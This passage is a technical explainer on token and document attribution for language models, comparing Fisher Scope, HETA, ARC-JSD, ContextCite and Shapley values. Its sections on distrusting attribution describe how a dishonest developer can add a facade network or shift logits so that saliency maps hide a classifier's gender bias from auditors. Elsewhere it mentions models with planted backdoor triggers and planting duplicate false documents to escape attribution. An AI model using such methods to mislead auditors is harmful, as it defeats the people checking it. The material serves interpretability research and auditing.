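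Fisher Scope keeps only the term for $u_1$. On 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which the last word of a passage depends on the whole passage, $u_1$ accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity of LLaMA-3.2 1B's hidden state. The top ten directions together accounted for about 65%, and it took more than a thousand to account for nearly all of it.

Dropping the other directions can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose the second direction has 10% of the sensitivity. Token A moves $y$ by 1 along $u_1$ and 0 along $u_2$. Token B moves it by 0.5 along $u_1$ and 3 along $u_2$. Fisher Scope gives A twice the score of B, although B has 2.7 times as much total information. Such cases seem to matter little in practice, at least for this model. Using 256 directions instead of one took 256 times as many backward passes and improved the results of an ablation test only slightly.

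Nothing is lost when only two tokens are likely, because $F_y$ has a single direction. The loss is probably greatest when many tokens are likely, which is also when the whole distribution is most useful as a target.

### Translating Dante

Liu and colleagues demonstrate this use with LLaMA-3.2 3B translating lines from Dante's *Inferno*. When the model reached "mondo", it gave "world" a high probability, and Fisher Scope traced the prediction to "mondo". A single logit would also have been a good target here.

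The phrase "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" (literally "I pray thee to ...") has no such word-for-word translation. The model's output distribution was spread over many tokens, each the start of a different phrasing, and Fisher Scope traced the predictions to several words of the Italian phrase.

A single target could miss a word that affects the output. Suppose that "pray", "beg" and "bring" are about equally likely, and that one Italian word raises the logit of "beg" and lowers that of "bring" without changing that of "pray". Semantic Scope with "pray" as its target gives this word a score of zero, but Fisher Scope can give it a high score because the word changes what the model is likely to write. Using the distribution is therefore better for finding which Italian words shaped the translation, however the model phrased it, but if the software happens to pick "pray", explaining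 why the model chose it over "beg" still requires a contrastive target.

The maps for Dante are illustrations that readers can only judge by eye. But in ablation tests on German-to-English translation, Fisher Scope did somewhat better than Semantic Scope on all six models.

### Confidence and columns of numbers

Temperature Scope measures only how strongly each context token affects the length of $y$. Since $z = \lVert y \rVert_2\, W\hat y$, lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the model more confident. For example, doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 raises the probability of "two" from 0.936 to 0.997. For a fixed direction $\hat y$, attributing the length is equivalent to attributing the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. But a context token can also change the direction of $y$, which may make "six"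 more likely than "two" or change the uncertainty in ways that the length does not capture.

Liu and colleagues recommend this variant for forecasting, where the model continues a list of two-digit numbers. In one example, the output distribution was bell-shaped over about 20 numbers. The correct value, 84, was only one of them, so Semantic Scope explained a small part of the prediction. Fisher Scope gave little weight to early numbers, perhaps because it also counts their effect on tokens that are not numbers.

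For a chaotic series whose patterns recur without repeating exactly, LLaMA-3.2 relied most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, which has no patterns to find, it relied more on recent numbers, with some exceptions. In one case, a sudden drop around position 100 had a high score, apparently because it resembled a drop just before the end of the list at position 360. If the attribution is right, the model based its prediction partly on a coincidental resemblance.

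### A deletion is not a tiny change

The Fisher formulas relate gradients to divergences only for small $\delta$. On the invented curve for the mosquito sentence, the second-order estimate of the JSD is 0.016 bits, but the true value is 0.86 bits. With two likely tokens, Fisher information contains the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the gradient of a probability, so using the whole distribution instead of a logit doesn't eliminate saturation.

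The approximation can also be too high. In the earlier example, where a deletion cuts the probability of "two" from 0.9 to one in a million, the sum of $d_v^2/P(v)$ is 9. That gives an estimated JSD of 1.62 bits, which is above the maximum of 1 bit, while the true value is 0.76 bits.

Scoring sentences raises a further problem because a sentence contains several tokens, and KL divergence grows with the square of their combined effect. If two words each change the log-odds of "two" by the same small amount, nudging both produces four times the KL divergence of nudging one when the changes are in the same direction, and none when they are in opposite directions. The matrices for single tokens don't include these interactions, so adding up token scores doesn't give the sentence's score, even for tiny nudges. Deletion also shifts the position of every later token, which no change to the embeddings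 reproduces. Fisher Scope is therefore not just a faster way to compute ARC-JSD, and only experiments can show how often the two agree.

### Curvature, masking and flow

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond to the limits of small nudges by adding a real ablation to the score. For context token $i$ and a chosen response token, the score is

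$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ in most of their tests.

$I_i$ is the KL divergence of the original output distribution from the distribution after masking token $i$ by replacing its embedding with a neutral one. This is leave-one-out applied to single tokens.

$S_i$ measures curvature using the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the response token's log-probability with respect to the context embeddings. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 components each, the table would have about 17 trillion entries. Pramanik and colleagues avoid building it by using backpropagation to compute its products with random vectors of +1s and −1s, then add up the absolute values of the results. The average of the Hessian over all the tokens the model might generate, weighted by their probabilities, is $-F$, where $F$ is the Fisher information.

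$M_i$ estimates how much of the token's information reaches the prediction. It combines the attention weights along all paths through the layers with the size of the vectors that attention passes on. The estimates for all tokens add up to 1.

Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by noting that gradients fail in flat regions. Their example is a unit that outputs zero until $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. At $(0, 0)$ its gradient is zero, although larger inputs would activate it. But the function is flat there, so its curvature is also zero. On the mosquito curve, removing the sentence lowers the log-probability of "two" by 3.05 nats. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.009 nats, and including curvature raises the prediction only to 0.055. Masking can detect this kind of influence, which curvature at the original prompt mostly misses.

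The formula for $S_i$ also uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to token $i$ itself, although an appendix defines $S_i$ over the full rows. The formula therefore misses interactions between tokens. For instance, a term $x_1 x_2$ in the log-probability would add nothing to either input's own second derivative.

The flow term can reverse the ranking that ablation gives. Suppose masking token A changes the distribution by 0.8 nats and masking token B changes it by 0.1, but the flow estimates are 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. If we ignore curvature, B ranks first, although masking A had eight times the effect. This reversal might be useful if masking produces unnatural inputs that exaggerate the effect of A, but it is an error if influence is defined as the effect of removing a token.

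### What each part adds

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they swapped the answer in a passage for a plausible alternative, then removed tokens in the order of their scores and measured the effect on the prediction. In another, they compared the top-ranked tokens with evidence that two OpenAI models had marked. The table gives averages over all four models, and higher is better in both columns.

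| Method | Removal after swapping the answer | Match with marked evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| HETA without curvature | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| HETA without KL | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| HETA without flow | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent, the best rival | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Every part of HETA helps, with flow contributing the most and curvature the least. The second column measures plausibility, since the marks show which evidence another model labeled relevant. The first column is closer to measuring faithfulness, but it favors HETA over purely gradient-based methods because HETA has already masked each token once.

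Another experiment makes it harder to tell what each part contributes. Pramanik and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, using Soft-NC, which perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how far the output distribution shifts. The full method scored 9.78. Without flow it scored 4.31, and the versions labelled as having only flow, only curvature or only KL scored 3.12, 2.89 and 2.23. KL's last place is odd, since KL directly measures how far masking a token shifts the output distribution.

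The labels may partly explain this. For three other measures, the paper gives identical figures for "KL only" and for the full formula with the weight of curvature set to zero, which still includes flow. The figures for "curvature only" match in the same way. Either flow made no difference to those measures, or the "only" versions included it. If they also included it in the Soft-NC test, removing curvature worsened the result more than removing flow did, which reverses the order in the table.

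Some of the other results can't be right as described. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts by joining part of a story to a science passage and a question about the science. In one prompt, the story is about a woman returning to her village after a storm, and the question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly happens. Their measure is the share of attribution on the marked science words minus the share on the story. The shares add up to at most 1, so the measure can't exceed 1, yet HETA's reported scores run from 4.25 to 5.10.

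The running times are also too short for masking each token separately. The paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts on GPT-J with one A100 chip, whether the prompts have 512 or 1,024 tokens. Masking every token in the 512-token prompts would require about half a million runs. These would take more than an hour, even at the chip's top speed and with the computation reused for all the tokens before the masked one.

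HETA's lead also depends heavily on the test. On LongRA, a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA had a Soft-NC of 10.3 on GPT-J, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 2.05 for the best of the nine competing methods. In a standard deletion test on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.52. GiLOT, an optimal transport method that was not in the first comparison, scored 0.59, which is not clearly different from HETA's score because results varied by up to 0.04 between runs.

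## The case for distrusting attribution scores

Two models can give every next token the same probability on every prompt and still get different attribution scores, which is a problem for anyone who reads a score as the reason for a response. Sceptics have found several ways to produce this mismatch. They have also shown that some scores look much the same after a network loses everything it has learned, and proved that one popular class of methods can't be used to answer certain questions about a model.

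### Adding the same amount to every logit

The simplest construction comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to the logit of every token. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_v + g}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_v}}{e^{g} \sum_u e^{z_u}} = p(v).$$

The model behaves exactly as before, but the gradient of the logit of token $t$ is now $\nabla z_t + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, this gradient can be made to highlight any word. Setting $g = h - z_t$ turns the logit into $h$, so the saliency map for "two" will highlight the word "the" if $h$ depends mainly on "the".

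A language model's weights can be changed to alter its attribution maps without altering its output probabilities. The logits are $z = Wy$, where $y$ is the last hidden state. Adding one vector $c$ to every row of $W$ shifts every logit by $c \cdot y$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, provided that the model keeps $W$ separate from its embedding table. Semantic Scope, the logit-based variant from Liu and colleagues, would then use the direction $w_t + c$ instead of $w_t$, the row of $W$ for target token $t$. If $c$ is long enough, the map looks nearly the same for every target token.

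Training doesn't rule this out, because the usual loss depends only on probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering VGG19, an image classifier. Afterward, heatmaps based on logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those based on probabilities didn't change.

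Choosing a different attribution target solves the problem. For the log-probability, the extra terms cancel because the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\nabla z_t + \nabla g - \sum_u p_u\,(\nabla z_u + \nabla g) = \nabla z_t - \sum_u p_u \nabla z_u = \nabla \log p_t.$$

$g$ cancels in a difference of two logits. It also doesn't affect KL divergence, JSD or Fisher information, which depend only on probabilities. Suppose that strengthening "wings" raises the logit of "two" by 0.8 and lowers that of "six" by 0.2, while strengthening "mosquito" raises both by 0.1. Then add to every logit a $g$ that rises by 3 when "mosquito" is strengthened. If we score tokens by their effect on the logit of "two", the score of "mosquito" rises from 0.1 to 3.1, well above the 0.8 for "wings". If we use the log-odds of "two" over "six" instead, "wings" still scores 1.0 and "mosquito" still scores 0.

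The objection therefore applies only to scores based on a single logit, but such scores are still used. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes a method for Llama and Mistral models that differentiates the logit of the next token. The gradient baseline in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response instead, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

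Logits can work better than probabilities as the target for gradient attribution. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used image classifiers with planted triggers, so the decisive pixels were known. Gradients and integrated gradients located the triggers better when the target was a logit. A likely reason is that probabilities saturate. Using the log-odds would avoid both the saturation and the arbitrary $g$.

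Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients, which can be anything, usually look sensible because a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what each class looks like, and the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained versions of one image network to make the implicit model better or worse. Gradients from the better versions were more accurate at finding pixels that didn't matter. They even found the pixels that didn't matter to the original network more accurately than that network's own gradients did. A clean-looking saliency map may therefore describe the training images more than the classifier's decision.

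### A ripple with a steep slope

Using log-probabilities does not fully protect gradient scores from manipulation if the model's outputs are allowed to change slightly. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target. The loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but its derivative can change by $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but each component of the gradient can change by 10. A leave-one-out score would change by at most 0.002, because it is the difference between two log-probabilities.

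In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues built language models that exploit this gap between values and slopes. They trained BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, for tasks such as judging sentiment. They then trained a small second network, the facade, to assign nearly equal probability to every possible answer while having very large gradients at chosen words. The merged model runs both networks side by side and adds their outputs, so BERT determines the prediction while the facade dominates the gradient.

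The merged models made the same prediction as the originals in 99% of sentiment cases and 98% of inference cases, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word of the text had the highest score, before and after merging with a facade that targeted that word.

| Task | Input times gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
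|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |

These scores used the gradient of the loss, so shifting all the logits equally would not have changed them. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which gender was a strong clue. Adding a facade that targeted common function words cut the average score of gendered pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006, while the classifier stayed about as accurate. An auditor who relied on the saliency map could have missed the gender bias.

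Integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, but plain gradients have that property too. A better explanation is probably that integrated gradients add up slopes along a path, and the positive and negative slopes of a nearly flat function cancel. However, when the researchers first trained the original sentiment model itself to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases.

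These 2020 results come from classifiers and a model that picks answers out of a passage. The construction should also work on current generative models, since any two networks can run side by side, but that is an inference. It also requires a dishonest developer, so someone checking which retrieved document an ordinary open model used has little reason to suspect a facade, though an outside auditor might have reason to.

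### Moving the zero point

Input times gradient has a weakness that plain gradients lack, because its score depends on where zero is. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If the shift is $m$ and a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, changing $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels it exactly:

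$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b.$$

The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients, so their saliency maps are identical. But their input-times-gradient scores differ, because the method multiplies the same gradient by a different input. A fully white pixel now scores zero, as the black ball did in the earlier example.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a black image, which shifts along with the data, and failed when it was a fixed image of zeros. Even the black baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The checkerboard appeared in the attribution map, although the network had cancelled it out and so could not have used it.

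A language model could store every embedding with a vector $m$ added and subtract it before the first layer, without changing its output. The earlier token with the gradient $(0.3, -0.4)$ and the embedding $(-1, 2)$ had a score of $-1.1$. With $m = (10, 0)$, its score becomes $2.7 - 0.8 = 1.9$, so a token that counted against the target now appears to support it. The norm of the gradient is 0.5 in both cases. JSD also stays the same, as long as the experimenter deletes the text rather than setting its embeddings to zero.

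No one builds models to treat the zero vector as missing information, and training may give it some other meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues against using it as a baseline because models that generate one token at a time never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. The paper instead uses a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, and starts its integrated gradients from the mask embedding. This solves the problem for diffusion models but not for most of the models people now use.

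### Scrambling the weights

A score that explains what a model has learned should change when what the model has learned changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests for image classifiers on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

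Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. With integrated gradients and input times gradient, the signs of the scores lost any relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline of a bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the image, which hadn't changed.

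The tests gave a different result for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated them on a BERT sentiment classifier. With random weights, the median similarity between the new integrated gradients scores and the originals was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. The researchers explain that a token's score is a sum over the components of its embedding, in which positive and negative terms cancel, so the scores don't preserve an outline of the input.

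The 2026 repetitions of the check used image models. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a vision transformer, integrated gradients changed the most. RISE, which masks random parts of an image and records the effect, gave nearly the same map by one measure of similarity, although its ranking of the patches got worse. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the SplitLRP method ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three layers of VGG16 were reset to untrained weights. There seems to be no published result for a current generative language model, although Bau Lab recommends the check in its course notes, which include code for GPT-2. The notes list integrated gradients as passing, which is more favorable than the original finding.

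*Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that maps can stay similar after a network is randomised because some structure from the input survives, so similarity doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT*, one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a failure, but only 10.9% of its top patches matched, close to the 10% expected by chance. Like the values in that map, gradient norms are never negative, so a test of them on a language model should compare the top-ranked tokens.

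Passing these checks proves little about an attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls them necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily.

JSD scores are calculated from the model's outputs, so they must depend on its weights. The ranking they produce could still be partly the same in an untrained network, for instance if deleting a long sentence changes the output more than deleting a short one regardless of the weights. Running ARC-JSD on a model with randomised weights would show how much of a ranking comes from such effects.

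### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output between baseline and input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

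Integrated gradients have both properties, and so do Shapley values, which the popular SHAP software estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

The theorem is about inferring how the model responds when one feature changes within a small range around its actual value. Choose any two possible responses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". A user sees the feature's score and has to decide which is true. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision among models with the first response, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then, for any way of deciding,

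$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. This result also requires that the baseline extend outside the small range and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks are.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises with a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of $-2$, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a slight increase in $x$ from the input raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The proof generalises this example by showing that, whatever the function does near the input, changing its shape further away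 can produce any score.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In this example, they correctly give 1 for A and −2 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient is always enough to tell whether the output responds to a feature. JSD isn't complete either, because the sentences' scores need not add up to the effect of deleting them all.

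The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might not reach it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

The theorem concerns local sensitivity, though, which may be the wrong thing to measure for context attribution. Someone who wants to know what a sentence contributed usually wants to know how the output would change if the sentence were removed, not if its embeddings changed slightly. In both models in the example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of moving the feature to the baseline. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to read integrated gradients as local sensitivity, but a weaker reason to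 reject them as estimates of the effect of removal. The known problems with using them for that purpose are the choice of baseline and interactions between tokens.

### Planted shortcuts

These arguments don't show how often the scores are wrong for a normally trained model. Measuring this requires cases where the decisive token is known in advance, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* creates. Bastings and colleagues invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to the inserted tokens alone. Adding these copies enlarged the training data by 20%. Models trained only on the original texts labelled 50% of new copies correctly, but models trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% correctly, so they must have used the inserted tokens.

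The tests used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token revealed the label. In another, that token revealed the label only if a second token was also present. In the last, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The precision figures given earlier for these tests came from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The results were very different for BERT, which is a transformer like current language models. The table shows average precision over the three shortcuts in each of three datasets.

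| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | – | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The norm, the simplest score and the one most exposed to saturation, was almost perfect on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input directly to its output, make the gradients less noisy. Current language models have them too, so the norm may also work well there, but this test can't confirm that because it used short classification tasks and a single training run per model.

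The poor results for input times gradient and for the zero baseline fit the complaint that zero has no special meaning. The choice between logit and probability made a real difference only for integrated gradients, where the logit was better on BERT with the mask baseline. This isn't evidence for the logits that Srinivas and Fleuret criticise, because these classifiers passed a single output through a sigmoid, so their "logit" was already a log-odds and no $g$ could cancel out.

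LIME, which hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results, did well on both networks. Bastings and colleagues didn't test JSD. It should find most shortcuts, since deleting a decisive token usually changes the prediction. But it could miss a shortcut when the rest of the review supports the same label.

Evidence from current language models with planted triggers is less reassuring, although it concerns internal features, not tokens. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models in which a hidden trigger switches the output to French. It uses gradients to rank features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into simpler parts. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper warns that a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even if changing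 it doesn't control the trigger. It therefore treats gradient scores only as support for direct interventions.

### The limits of a deletion

Since JSD compares the outputs of two runs of the model, a facade that leaves those outputs unchanged can't affect the score. To manipulate it, a dishonest developer would have to change how the model responds to the shortened prompt. That may be possible. Wang and colleagues note that others had already manipulated the results of LIME and SHAP, which also work by altering the input. But deleting a whole sentence often leaves ordinary text, which should be harder for a model to recognize as a test than a prompt full of blanks.

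A more common problem is that deleting text shows only what happens when that text is missing. Suppose two models both give "two" a probability of 0.95 with the mosquito sentence and 0.50 without it, with the rest on "four", so their JSD is the same. When "a pair of wings" is changed to "two pairs of wings", one model switches to "four" because it was using the number in the sentence. The other still answers "two" because the sentence had only helped it recall a fact learned in training. No score based on the deletion can distinguish these models, but running each one on the edited sentence can.

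*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods on six models, cautions that the results of deleting a token depend on whether one masks it or replaces it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In their example, which tests whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, catching such a response more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

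## Evidence that is repeated or needed jointly

Gradient saliency and ARC-JSD both score each piece of the context with all the others in place. This works well when each piece affects the response independently. It can fail badly when two documents state the same fact, or when the answer combines a fact from one document with a fact from another.

### Either document, or both

Let $a$ and $b$ be the presence of two documents, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let $f$ be the probability of the answer. If either document is enough,

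$$f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b),$$

and if the model needs both, $f = ab$. Both functions equal 1 when the two documents are present and 0 when neither is.

When either document is enough, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero because the second document is fully present. Deleting only the first document leaves $f$ at 1, so its leave-one-out score is zero too. The second document also scores zero on both measures, although removing the two documents together would take the probability from 1 to 0.

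When the model needs both documents, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b = 1$, and deleting either document takes $f$ from 1 to 0. Each document scores 1, so the scores add up to twice the effect of removing both documents.

The problem also matters for less extreme language models. Suppose two retrieved documents both mention a mosquito's pair of wings, and the probability of "two" is 0.95 with both documents, 0.94 with either one and 0.30 with neither. If "two" has only one alternative, deleting one document gives a JSD of about 0.0003 bits, and deleting both gives 0.37 bits. Under Li and colleagues' proposed cut-off of 0.02 bits, the software would mark no passage as used.

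Gradients may do better than deletion in some of these cases, because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose an attention step gives half its weight to each of two identical copies of a fact. Deleting one copy shifts its weight to the other, and the average stays the same. A small change to one copy moves the average by half as much, so the gradient need not be zero. Duplicating a document in real prompts and comparing the gradient and deletion scores would show how often this happens.

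These errors matter when scores determine payments. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) propose that search engines pay publishers for their contributions to generated answers. If two publishers supplied the same fact, leave-one-out would pay neither of them. If they supplied different facts and the answer needed both, it would pay each publisher the full value of the answer, or twice that value in total.

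### Boise and Ratata

Li and colleagues give two examples of questions that need two facts, and the scores are split very differently between the facts. In the Ratata example, the birth-date sentence scored 18.64 and the one linking the singer to the group only 0.11. The other question asks where the grocery company that owns the Tom Thumb supermarkets is based. The passage that places the company, Albertsons, in Boise scored 6.73, and the one that identifies Tom Thumb as part of Albertsons scored 6.14.

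Repetition could explain the 0.11, because a second sentence also links the singer, Mauro Scocco, to the group. Let $d$ stand for the birth-date sentence and $l_1$ and $l_2$ for the two linking sentences. If the model needs the date and at least one link,

$$f = d\,\big(1 - (1-l_1)(1-l_2)\big).$$

Leave-one-out then gives 1 to the date and 0 to each link, which is close to the published pattern. But the model may also have known from training who sang in Ratata. Or the link may have mattered only for the singer's name. The response names Scocco before it gives the date, and ARC-JSD keeps the response fixed, so the model already has the name when it predicts the date. The model may also have skipped the link and picked the only birth date that seemed to fit.

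Deleting both linking sentences together would test the first explanation. If the divergence stayed small, replacing the singer and the group with invented names would rule out prior knowledge. Measuring the divergence only at "Mauro" would show whether the link mattered for the name. Adding another musician's birth date to the context would show whether the model was taking a shortcut.

The nearly equal scores for Tom Thumb are consistent with the model needing both passages to answer "Boise", because deleting either would then have the full effect. However, the response then restates both facts, so each passage may have influenced only its own part of the restatement. Deleting both passages would help distinguish these cases. The joint score should be near the sum, 12.87, if the passages influenced different words, and nearer to 6 or 7 if they influenced the same words. Scoring only the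 first "Boise", which comes before the restatement, would be a more direct test.

The sentence splitter also joined the Boise passage to the end of another article, about a character whose Brazilian nickname alludes to Tom Thumb, so the 6.73 includes the effect of deleting that text too.

### Random combinations

ContextCite can detect repetition because it drops each sentence with probability one half, so about a quarter of its runs leave out both copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the linear model to the log-odds of the response, which are unbounded. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero.

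If only a few sentences matter, LASSO can find them from far fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear model fitted well.

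To support the assumption that few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant ones. On Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the 95th percentile was six, even though some contexts had hundreds of sentences. But they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. The count could therefore miss facts that a context states twice, and the true number may be higher in such contexts.

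Whether two documents look redundant also depends on the scale. Suppose the log-odds of "two" are −1 with neither document, and each document adds 4. The probability is 0.27 with neither, 0.95 with one and 0.999 with both, so the second document seems to add almost nothing on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, which ContextCite uses, each document adds 4 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction.

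The table compares the methods on the invented functions above. The last row is from a linear model fitted to the probabilities of all combinations, without LASSO or the conversion to log-odds.

| Method | Either enough: each document | Both needed: each document | Ratata: date | Ratata: each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
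| Linear fit to random ablations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The table supports Li and colleagues' objection that a linear surrogate obscures interactions. The linear fit gives the same scores whether either document is enough or the model needs both, although deleting one document changes nothing in the first case and eliminates the answer in the second. With both documents present, it predicts 1.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, while the true value is 1 in both. But ARC-JSD doesn't score interactions either.

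Random ablation also works less well as the number of copies grows. If five documents state a fact and any one is enough, each document affects the output only in runs that leave out the other four, so its weight falls to 1/16. LASSO could then set all five weights to zero. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same false document several times.

### Sharing credit by order of arrival

Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the original response when the context contains only the documents in $S$. With $n$ documents in the full set $D$, the Shapley value of document $i$ is

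$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what document $i$ adds to the documents already there, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those documents come before it. If either of two documents is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 1/2. With five copies, each gets 1/5, more than the 1/16 from random ablation.

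Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions for every function $v$, however much its inputs interact. The scores add up to the total effect, documents that contribute equally get equal scores, a document that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) are therefore mistaken when they say, in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, that these conditions generally fail for retrieved documents because the documents interact.

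The score can also be negative, unlike JSD. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) interprets a negative value as a sign that the search system should not have retrieved the document for that query.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the context. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but the 94 sentences of an average MuSiQue context have about $2 \times 10^{28}$. The values can instead be estimated by sampling random orders or with Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to sampled subsets, as ContextCite does, but gives the most weight to very small and very large ones. Some shortcuts again ignore how documents interact. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses an approximation that treats documents as independent, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic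 because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

### Ten documents, five of them relevant

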